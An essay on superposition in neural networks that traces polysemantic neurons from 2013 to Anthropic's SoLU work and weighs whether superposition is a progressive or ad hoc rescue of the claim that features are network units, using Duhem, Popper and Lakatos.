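# Superposition and the claim that features are the units of neural networks

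## The claim, the anomaly and how a theory can be protected

Superposition is the idea that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has units, by letting those properties share units. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to explain what a trained network does by finding the parts and causal steps inside it. The field exists because nobody writes a network's rules by hand. Designers choose how many layers of units a network has and how the layers connect, and an automatic training process then adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the network can look at every weight, but doing so usually explains very little about how the network works.

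*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, claimed that the basic units of neural networks are features, which are detectors for recognisable things such as curves, wheels or dog heads. The weights join these features into larger mechanisms called circuits. The claim that features are the units remained central to the research that followed, known as the circuits program. But the essay also described neurons that respond to several unrelated things at once, and offered superposition as the reason. Over the following years, researchers came to treat this explanation as a premise. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) said that a core, if not universal, working assumption of the field is that features are the fundamental components of networks, and gave superposition as the usual account of how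 networks encode them.

One can read that history in two ways. When the researchers met a difficulty, they may have found the right correction and improved their theory, or they may have adopted an assumption that protected the original claim from this difficulty and later ones. Deciding between these readings requires some terms from neural network research and the philosophy of science.

### Neurons, directions and features

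A neuron is one unit of a layer. For each input it produces a single number, its activation. It computes this number by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and, in many networks, applying a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

If a layer has only two neurons, and a photograph gives neuron 1 an activation of 3 and neuron 2 an activation of 4, the pair can be plotted on graph paper as the point (3, 4). Another photograph will usually give a different point. The plane containing these points is the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so nobody can draw their activation spaces, but the arithmetic is the same.

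A direction in this space defines a weighted sum of neuron activations. The direction (0.6, 0.8) means "0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.8 times neuron 2", and for the photograph above it gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Geometrically, 5 is how far the point (3, 4) lies along an arrow drawn from the origin towards (0.6, 0.8). Each neuron is also a direction. Neuron 1 is (1, 0), which gives 3, and neuron 2 is (0, 1), which gives 4. No neuron in this layer has the activation 5, but a neuron in the next layer can compute it in one step, because neurons take weighted sums of their inputs. The main reason to take directions seriously as carriers of information is that the rest of the network can easily use whatever lies along them.

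"Feature" is harder to define. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines it as a scalar function of the input (one number for each input) and adds that in the essay features are directions, often single neurons. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers also use the word for something outside the network, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind call the internal thing that carries a representation the vehicle, and what it represents the content. It helps to keep "feature" for the content, a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, and "direction" for the vehicle. The claim that features correspond to directions could then be false, whereas defining a feature as a direction would make it true whatever the network does.

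### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of the features-as-units claim, the neuron version, is that each neuron encodes one feature. Williams and colleagues trace this idea to early work on image classifiers, which suggested that single units might stand for attributes such as red or a vertical edge. The weaker direction version is that each feature is a direction in activation space, which may or may not coincide with a neuron. Olah and colleagues asserted the direction version, but said they often found it most helpful to talk about individual neurons.

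Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input, contradict the neuron version but not the direction version. (A neuron that responds to one property is monosemantic.) The essay's example is a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The earlier layer with two neurons can show why such a neuron is compatible with the direction version. This time the layer has two features to represent, "cat" and "car", each either absent (0) or present (1).

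In the tidy arrangement, a cat produces the activations (1, 0) and a car produces (0, 1). Neuron 1 is the cat neuron, neuron 2 is the car neuron, and both versions of the claim hold. Rotating both directions by about 37 degrees moves the cat direction to (0.8, 0.6) and the car direction to (−0.6, 0.8).

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along the cat direction | Reading along the car direction |
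|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Car only | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 2 now goes up for cats and up for cars. Someone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic, and rightly. Yet the last two columns are perfect: the network has lost nothing, and anyone who knows the two directions can read off both features without error. (The example lets activations go negative. In a layer that replaces negative values with zero, the recovery would no longer be exact.)

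This layer still holds only as many features as it has neurons, so a polysemantic neuron alone is not evidence that a network represents more features than neurons. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Adding a third feature, "dog", to the two-neuron layer would force such an overlap, because a plane has no room for a third direction at right angles to the other two. A reading along one direction would then pick up some of whatever was active along the others, an error researchers call interference.

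The accounts of the rotated layer and the crowded one both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In its usual form, the hypothesis also implies that the further an activation lies along a direction, the more strongly the network represents the concept.

Polysemantic neurons don't refute the direction version, partly because it rules out less than the neuron version. A researcher can test the neuron version by checking every neuron, but there are infinitely many directions, so one who fails to find a direction for "car" may have looked in the wrong place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers must posit and then discover. Before measurements can provide evidence about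 such entities, researchers have to assume how many there are, how to find them and what would count as one.

### Why a failed prediction spares the core claim

More than a century ago, the French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment never tests one hypothesis by itself. His example was Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Combined with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light travels slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, took such a result to refute the projectile theory. But the error might as easily lie in one of the assumptions about how matter acts on the projectiles, and Duhem thought that physicists who cared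 to could have built a projectile optics that agreed with Foucault's result. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the source of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Let C be the core claim, O the prediction, and A everything else needed to derive O. The theory entails that if C and A are both true, then O is true. Observation shows that O is false, so C and A are not both true. Logic allows scientists to give up either C or some part of A. The members of A are auxiliary hypotheses, which are added assumptions that connect a core claim to observations and that a scientist can change while keeping the core.

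The claim is that features are the units of neural networks and correspond to directions. One assumption that can be added to it is that each feature has its own neuron. Together they imply that each neuron responds to one thing, but many neurons don't. A researcher may then drop the claim, or keep it and replace the added assumption. Superposition is one candidate for the replacement.

Researchers have fewer assumptions to blame for an anomaly in a neural network than physicists had with Foucault's light beams. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can observe every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. This rules out much of what a physicist might blame, such as a faulty instrument or a bad theory of the instrument. The assumptions that could still be at fault are mostly about interpretation, namely what a feature is and how to recognise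 one.

### Neptune, Vulcan and the ad hoc rescue

Blaming an auxiliary hypothesis can be good science. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus did not follow the orbit that astronomers calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France independently worked out where an eighth planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within one degree of it. Galle wrote to Le Verrier that "the planet of which you indicated the position really exists" (quoted in Mayer 2012).

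Mercury's orbit also conflicted with Newton's laws. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves forward slightly faster than they predict. Le Verrier tried the same remedy and proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but Vulcan does not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the anomaly resisted satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced the Newtonian core that Vulcan was meant to protect.

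The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must make claims that observation could show to be false. He therefore needed a rule for when a scientist may blame an auxiliary hypothesis, since one who may always do so need never admit a refutation. His rule, as the blog post *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (2018) quotes it, accepts an auxiliary hypothesis only if adding it "does not diminish the degree of falsifiability or testability" of the theory. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a rescue is legitimate if it yields new predictions that could fail and ad hoc if it yields none. Popper cited Neptune as a legitimate rescue and Marxism as an ad hoc one, because Marxists explained the survival of capitalism by the work of counter-revolutionaries but would not specify which actions were to blame or what to expect next.

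Vulcan passes this test because it had a predicted position where astronomers could look for it, and they did. When Le Verrier proposed it, the form of the proposal gave no reason to think it worse than Neptune. Vulcan would have become ad hoc only if its defenders had responded to the failed searches by adding, say, that the planet reflects no light. So the rule separates honest rescues from evasive ones, but observation is still needed to find out which honest rescues are true. Nor does a successful rescue establish the theory's core, since Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune and is still false.

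The dispute over ad hocness is partly about what "ad hoc" means. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, whose account of Popper the blog post disputes, call the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc and say that it was vindicated anyway. They mean that astronomers invented it to deal with one difficulty. In that sense, superposition was ad hoc when Olah and his colleagues used it to explain polysemantic neurons, and so is nearly every good explanation of an anomaly. Popper's sense is more useful here because it concerns what the hypothesis exposes to test.

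### From single rescues to a whole program

Popper's rule applies to one rescue at a time. Around 1970, Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher and Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, offered a way to assess a theory over many revisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he described a research program as a sequence of theories that share a hard core. Scientists decide in advance not to count failed predictions against the core. They instead blame a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust or replace as needed. Lakatos had no objection to this, and he thought astronomers had been right to stay with Newton's theory through decades of trouble with Mercury's orbit.

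Lakatos called a program progressive if each adjusted theory predicts novel facts that its predecessor did not, and if some of those predictions come true. A program is degenerating if the adjusted theories predict nothing new, or if their predictions keep failing. For him, a prediction counts for little if a competing program makes it too, or if everyone already knew the fact (he later softened this). His favourite example of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet, which Edmond Halley had predicted from Newton's theory.

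Verdicts under this scheme are provisional, so a program's poor record at one date is a reason to doubt it but doesn't prove that it has failed. In 1974 Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the program attributing group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental program overtook its hereditarian rival.

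The other is that a core claim can survive by covering fewer cases. Lakatos studied this in mathematics, using Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two. A cube obeys it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A picture frame with mitred corners does not, since 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One can save the formula by restricting it to "normal" solids, those without holes or tunnels, but this also excludes some solids that obey the original formula, such as a cube with a square hole drilled straight through it (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). If such restrictions continue, the formula ends up holding only for the solids for which it holds, which makes it empty even though its wording is unchanged. A claim about features can be protected in the same way, because "feature" is at least as easy to redefine as "polyhedron" was.

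### Four questions for superposition

Superposition lets researchers keep the claim that features are the units of neural networks despite polysemantic neurons, but that alone does not make it suspect. Whether this defence resembles Neptune, Vulcan or something less respectable than either depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Did it predict anything beyond the anomaly? Le Verrier's hypothesis gave a place in the sky as well as an explanation of Uranus. The counterpart would be some measurable fact about networks other than the existence of polysemantic neurons.
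2. Did anyone confirm such a prediction independently? Galle's telescope would have shown an empty patch of sky if there had been no planet there, whatever he believed about Newton. A method that takes superposition for granted in order to find features is in a weaker position to confirm it.
3. What observation would have counted against it? The best evidence is a result that researchers named in advance as one they would accept as a refutation, or at least one that the hypothesis clearly excludes.
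4. Did the core claim lose content on the way? "Features are the units of networks" may have come to cover fewer cases since 2020, or "feature" may have come to mean whatever the current method finds.

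## Polysemantic neurons and the first appeal to superposition, 2013 to 2020

In 2013, researchers usually studied what a neuron detects by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for something they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this for single neurons and for randomly chosen directions in activation space. They used AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and a network trained on handwritten digits, and they drew the images from data the networks had not seen in training. The digits that most activated a single neuron shared some property, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom. The digits that scored highest along a random direction also shared a property, such as a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues could see no difference between the two kinds of result, with either digits or photographs.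 They concluded that meaning is found in the activation space as a whole rather than specifically in individual neurons.

This threatened the idea that features correspond to directions, as well as the idea that each neuron encodes one feature. If any direction seems meaningful, then "features correspond to directions" is true but useless, because it doesn't pick out the directions that matter to the network. But the test was easy to pass. Two images that activate a layer in similar ways have similar values along every direction, so the top images for almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. Szegedy and colleagues also judged the resemblance by eye, and they acknowledged that looking at the top images doesn't explain a network's behaviour on all other inputs.

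*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score for how well the image regions where a neuron is active overlap with the regions that people have labelled with a concept. The paper tested whether interpretable neurons are common because most directions are interpretable or because training settles on a special set of axes that line up with concepts. The researchers rotated AlexNet's activation space at random. As in the two-neuron example above, a rotation loses no information, so if most directions were interpretable, the new axes should have been as interpretable as the old ones. They were significantly less so, and for most concepts the best single neuron matched better than the best combination from the rotated space.

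In *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reported that, in their experience, random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did. This was consistent with both papers. Researchers therefore had good reason to study networks one neuron at a time, and the neurons they could not interpret stood out as exceptions.

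### Neurons that mix unrelated things

A neuron can respond to very different images and still detect one thing. A "grocery store" neuron, for example, should respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shop front seen from the car park. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) set out to show such varieties separately. They clustered the images that most activated a neuron and averaged 15 images from each cluster. Starting from each average, they adjusted the pixels to maximise the neuron's activation while keeping the picture reasonably natural, which gave one synthetic picture per cluster. For the output neurons of an AlexNet-type network, the pictures showed varieties of a single class, such as bell peppers of different colours.

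Some pictures of neurons in the two layers just before the output seemed to blend unrelated objects. One looked like a scuba diver combined with a turtle, and the 15 images that activated that neuron most included divers, turtles, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might describe it best. If so, the neuron is monosemantic and detects a property that nobody had thought to look for. They also left open whether the mixture came from impure clusters in their method or whether the neuron really was an amalgam that the network used for many classes. Two other visualization methods did not settle the question.

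*Feature Visualization* gave a harder case from GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, another classifier trained on photographs. Neuron 4e:55 (neuron 55 in the layer mixed4e) responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. No single phrase covers cats, foxes and cars the way "something underwater" covers whales and divers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took such examples to suggest that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks, and turned to directions. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a direction whose synthetic picture showed a black-and-white mosaic. But they admitted they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether any directions were particularly meaningful.

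The name came a few months later, when Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, described "poly-semantic" neurons that respond to a mixture such as "cat" and "car". They were discussing whether readers should trust displays that label each neuron with a picture. One remedy they proposed was to rotate the axes until each one meant a single thing. That would work for a layer with no more features than neurons, but it cannot separate a larger number of features, because rotation does not change the number of axes. The paper does not mention superposition. It says that GoogLeNet's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons the team was still investigating, so they were finding polysemantic neurons in one of the better networks for reading neurons individually.

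### Superposed vectors, without polysemantic neurons

Representing several things by adding their vectors together is an older idea. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that a network could represent a structured object, such as a sentence, as a sum of vectors that each bind a role to whatever fills it. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. They used it to model the visual part of the brain, treating neurons as the dictionary elements. Researchers who now apply the method to artificial networks instead start from the neurons' activations and look for a dictionary hidden in them.

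Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, brought the two ideas together for word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, 300 of them in their main experiments, that an algorithm assigns to a word on the basis of the words that occur near it. The word "tie" gets one vector although it can mean a garment or a drawn match. Arora and colleagues argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the senses would have had if each had been a separate word, and they said that the senses lie in "linear superposition". Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. If "tie" had only two senses, and meant the garment three times out of four, then

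v(tie) ≈ 0.75 × v(garment) + 0.25 × v(drawn match).

They derived this from a statistical model of how text arises and tested it on invented words whose senses they knew. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both members of each pair with one made-up word throughout the text, and computed a vector for the made-up word. The formula predicts that vector from the two original ones. The cosine similarity between the predicted and computed vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was about 0.9 with ten pairs. It was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. This is good evidence, because the test did not assume that the senses could be recovered from the sum.

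Recovery is the harder step, since one vector can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore split all the word vectors at once. They looked for about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, such that every word vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. Each atom has to be useful for many words, so one that helps represent "tie" also has to help represent words like "trousers" and "blouse". The five atoms for "tie" were for clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last one or two atoms for a word were often mistakes, and Arora and colleagues discarded about 100 atoms as meaningless. Searches from different random starting points found largely the same set, which suggests that most of the atoms reflect the data rather than accidents of the search.

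A layer that holds 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions is in superposition in the sense defined above. But word vectors posed no puzzle about polysemantic neurons, because nobody expected a single entry in a word vector to mean anything. Szegedy and colleagues had already pointed out that one can rotate a whole set of word vectors without loss, so the individual entries are unlikely to carry meaning.

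Gabriel Goh applied the same approach to deep networks in a blog post, *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016). Other researchers had found that averaging the activations for a few smiling faces gives a "smile" direction, and that adding it to another face's activations makes that face smile. Goh reasoned that if directions carry meanings, the whole list of activations might be a sum of a few such directions. In a space with many dimensions, the vectors in a sum can be recovered if there are few of them and they are different enough, whereas a total of 5 doesn't reveal which numbers were added. Using the same dictionary algorithm as Arora and colleagues, he found directions for sunglasses, facial hair and lighting in a model of faces.

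Goh also tried the decomposition on a network that writes captions for photographs. Its caption for a picture of a keyboard and Lego figures mentioned computer equipment but not the figures. The decomposition contained a "keyboard" direction and a "skateboarder" direction, so the network had represented the figures, but incorrectly. Goh ended by asking whether the structure came from the data or from the design of the networks, and whether sparse sums were the true form of the representation or only an approximation.

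Goh did not discuss polysemantic neurons either. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote with five others and published in March 2020, appears to be the first publication to connect the two subjects. Olah had presented its ideas in a 2019 keynote talk and informally at several institutions, so the link is probably somewhat older than the paper.

### Three claims and a warning

*Zoom In* makes three claims about neural networks:

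1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims deliberately speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of Schwann's claims, that the cell is the unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was in their words "horribly wrong". They thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even at that risk. They also meant their claims both as empirical claims and as advice on a useful way to understand networks. Unlike an empirical claim, such advice can't be refuted by a failed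 prediction, and only becomes less attractive when it stops producing results.

Olah and colleagues were most cautious about the third claim, for which they said they had only anecdotal evidence, mainly that two kinds of low-level feature had turned up in several image networks. They added that, unlike the other two, this claim would not be completely fatal to their research if it proved false. So they already regarded the claim about features as one the research could not do without, which is close to what Lakatos meant by a hard core.

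Olah and colleagues' main evidence for that claim came from neurons. One family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curves, each preferring a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For example, images generated to activate them contain curves, and as a curve slowly rotates, one neuron stops responding and the next starts. They also set the weights by hand to implement their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original neurons. These arguments made a strong case for some neurons, though Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the arguments could not exclude a rare second cause of activation.

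### What made 4e:55 a problem

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues returned to neuron 4e:55 and argued that it was not detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars. Images optimized to activate it showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable by itself.

Optimized images can be misleading evidence of what a neuron responds to. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) later showed that adding a "fooling circuit" to a network can make its neurons produce arbitrary optimized images without changing the network's accuracy. Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1, and the photographs that activate 4e:55 show the same mixture, so the neuron is very probably polysemantic. The number of meanings it has is less certain, because the count depends on how an observer groups the images. The meanings listed for this neuron were cats, foxes and cars in 2017, and cat faces,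 cat legs and car fronts in 2020.

Polysemantic neurons were a problem for the second claim as much as for the first. Suppose that a neuron responds to wheels and whiskers, and has a strong positive weight to a neuron in the next layer that responds to cars and cats. The weight might be there because wheels are evidence for cars or because whiskers are evidence for cats, but it also connects wheels to cats and whiskers to cars. With two meanings on each side, one weight covers four connections, and with five it covers 25, so the weight alone can't show how much each one matters. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge to their program for this reason.

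### The car circuit

Olah and colleagues drew their explanation from one example, a neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 that detects cars. It combines features from earlier layers and responds most when windows appear in the upper part of the image region it covers and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no such neuron. Instead, the car neuron connects to several neurons that mostly detect dogs, which spreads the car feature across them. They called this superposition, and believed it lets the network use fewer neurons for cars and keep the rest for more important tasks.

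"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" states that the car circuit suggests polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Networks have no intentions, so this has to mean that training favours the mixture. The network had already separated cars from everything else in mixed4c and mixed them with dogs afterwards, so the mixture can't be explained by a failure to separate them. Neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, would not rule out that explanation by itself. The network might never have managed to tell cats from cars, perhaps because the computations that recognise them are tangled together from the start.

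A mixture of this kind is only useful if later layers can undo it. For example, in a layer of four neurons, each feature could activate a different pair. There are six such pairs, so the layer could hold six features. "Dog" might activate neurons 1 and 2, "car" neurons 1 and 3, and "bird" neurons 2 and 3. A neuron in the next layer could then detect "dog" by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1, and replacing any negative result with zero. Similar neurons could detect "car" and "bird".

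| Image contains | Activations of neurons 1 to 4 | "Dog" reading | "Car" reading | "Bird" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

As long as each image contains one of the six things, every reading is correct, even though each neuron taken alone is polysemantic. An image with both a dog and a car gives readings that are too high for the two things present, and a reading for a bird that isn't there. That is interference, and the network can avoid it by letting features share neurons only if they seldom appear together. Olah and colleagues stated this as a condition: the next layers can recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't co-occur. (They also noted that a space with many dimensions has room for vastly more directions that are nearly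 at right angles than directions that are exactly so.)

The condition makes the explanation testable. If superposition saves neurons but causes interference, features that share neurons should appear together less often than other features do. Researchers could have checked this by counting how often features appear together. Of the claims in *Zoom In*, this came closest to a specific prediction like Le Verrier's of Neptune's position.

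### How far one circuit goes

The car circuit shows that the network contains a neuron for cars and that the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly respond to something else. The rest of Olah and colleagues' account was interpretation. They did not show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, and a car feature would also be spread over several neurons if the layer had merely rotated its axes. They also did not report measuring how accurately later layers recover dogs or cars.

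The car feature's presence in dog neurons is weaker evidence for the co-occurrence condition than it looks. InceptionV1's classes include about a hundred dog breeds, and Olah and colleagues observed elsewhere in *Zoom In* that the network has a large number of dog neurons. If the car feature had been spread across neurons at random, many of them would probably have been dog neurons. Supporting the condition would require showing that the car feature is absent from neurons for things that do appear with cars, such as roads or traffic lights, and *Zoom In* reports no such comparison.

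Neuron 4e:55 only partly fits the condition that features sharing a neuron rarely occur together. Cats and cars seldom appear in the same photograph, but a cat's face and legs often do. One reasonable reply is that the face and legs are both evidence of a cat, so a later layer loses little by confusing them. But the prediction then rules out fewer observations, because features could share a neuron if they either rarely occurred together or could be confused with little harm.

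It is also unclear how widely the example applies. Olah and colleagues reported seeing patterns such as superposition repeatedly in InceptionV1 and other models, but the car circuit is the only case that *Zoom In* works through, and InceptionV1's neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Lecomte later argued that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally during training, not only as a way to save space. In 2020, *Zoom In* listed superposition as only one of several recurring patterns, or "circuit motifs", along with the way the network combines left-facing and right-facing dog heads into a single detector.

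### From neurons to directions

The appeal to superposition did not change the wording of the first claim. Because that claim was about directions, Olah and colleagues could describe 4e:55 as a neuron where several directions overlap. Researchers could also still calculate the connections between features, at least in principle. If they know the direction of a feature in one layer and of another in the next, they can multiply the weight between each pair of neurons by the two neurons' shares in those directions, then add up the results to get the weight between the features. Repeating this for each pair of features gives a separate weight for each of the 25 connections that could not be separated before.

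Interpreting a network with superposition depends on knowing which directions represent its features. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying neurons one at a time, but nobody can study every direction that way. The seven arguments about curve detectors can test whether a given neuron or direction detects curves, but most of them start from a candidate, and under superposition researchers can't assume that neurons are the right candidates. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that researchers can no longer hope to read a network's algorithm from its neurons, and must first transform the activations into a more interpretable form. *Zoom In* proposed either "unfolding" a network, so that its polysemantic neurons become pure features, or training networks that have no polysemantic neurons, but it did not explain how to do either.

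Some independent evidence supported treating directions as the units. Researchers had often found directions that encode single features by using statistical methods that summarise many neurons with a few combinations, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites this as support. However, those methods look for fewer directions than there are neurons, so their success is only weak evidence about whether a layer has more feature directions than neurons.

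The meaning of "feature" also began to shift. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a "polysemantic feature", with the cat and car neuron 4e:55 as its example, and a "pure feature", which responds to only one thing. In this sense 4e:55 is itself a feature, and it would be hard to find anything in a network that isn't. The claim that features are the units of neural networks then has content only because Olah and colleagues add that features are typically meaningful, meaning that they respond to some property of the input that a person can state. In the passages on superposition, however, the features are cars and dogs, and the network stores them in neurons. If "feature" is used this way, a neuron that makes no sense is not evidence against the claim that features are meaningful.

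Polysemantic neurons made the claim harder to test with the methods of 2020. Olah and colleagues had described circuits as "very much falsifiable" because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. With pure neurons, a researcher can easily test this by weakening the weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron and checking whether the network gets worse at recognizing cars. With polysemantic neurons, the same change also affects whatever else the two neurons represent, so a failed prediction might mean that the explanation of the circuit was wrong or only that the researcher had missed some of the features.

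## An architecture meant to remove superposition, and a toy model of it, 2021 to 2022

*Zoom In* was about networks that classify photographs. By the end of 2021 Olah was working at Anthropic, an AI company, where he and his colleagues were trying to explain language models in the same way. Most language models are transformers, networks that split text into short pieces called tokens and predict the next one. A transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are ordinary layers of neurons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021, explained how attention heads work in small transformers without MLP layers.

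Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, explained why the team had not got further. They could rewrite an attention-only network as an equivalent one that makes no reference to the intermediate activations, so they did not need to interpret those activations. The nonlinear functions in MLP layers prevent this. Elhage and colleagues compared a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables, because a line of code makes little sense until one knows what its variables hold. But many neurons in language models responded to unrelated things, and this problem seemed more severe than in vision models. The team had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer despite considerable effort.

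A single neuron has reason to represent a feature only if its axis is special in some way. A layer surrounded only by weighted sums, such as word vectors, has no special axes, because it can be rotated without changing what the network computes. In an MLP layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the network's behavior. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something about the network sets its neuron axes apart from all other directions. This gives training an incentive to align features with neurons but doesn't guarantee that it will. They proposed superposition to explain why features can fail to align with neurons despite this incentive.

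### Making it costly to spread a feature

Elhage and colleagues tried one of the remedies that *Zoom In* had proposed, which was to train networks without polysemantic neurons. They replaced the usual activation function of the MLP layers with one they called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's activations into positive shares that add up to one, and the largest activations get nearly all of the total. SoLU then multiplies each activation by its share. The paper gives these rounded examples for a layer of four neurons:

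| Activations before SoLU | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |

A feature that puts a total activation of 4 on one neuron keeps all of it, while a feature that spreads the same total evenly over four neurons keeps a total of only 1. This makes training more likely to give features their own neurons.

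In preliminary experiments the neurons became much easier to interpret, but the networks performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger networks. Elhage and colleagues removed this penalty by following SoLU with layer normalization (LayerNorm), a common step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard overall size. SoLU networks with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion weights, then performed as well as ordinary networks 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

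### Blind ratings and hidden features

Some of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which network each one came from. At each of five network sizes, they took 60 neurons from the SoLU network and 60 from an ordinary network. A rater spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages with the strong activations highlighted, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

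In networks with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. The SoLU neurons included one for text in base64 (a code that looks like random letters and digits), one for numbers that count people, and one each for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. At 64 layers, 33% of ordinary neurons and 42% of SoLU neurons passed, but with 60 neurons of each kind, that gap could easily be chance. A 16-layer control network with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU networks, so SoLU may not account for the whole gain.

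LayerNorm also made the result harder to interpret. It divides by the overall size of the activations, so multiplying them all by a constant does not change its output. For example, (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.02, 0, 0.02, 0) come out the same. If SoLU has shrunk a feature that is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can therefore restore it to full strength, as long as no feature with its own neuron is strongly active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to "smuggle" superposed features through in small activations this way.

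They checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description, using activations from before and after LayerNorm. After LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check covered only one neuron, and the person sorting the passages knew which were which, but the team believed the result because the effect was so large.

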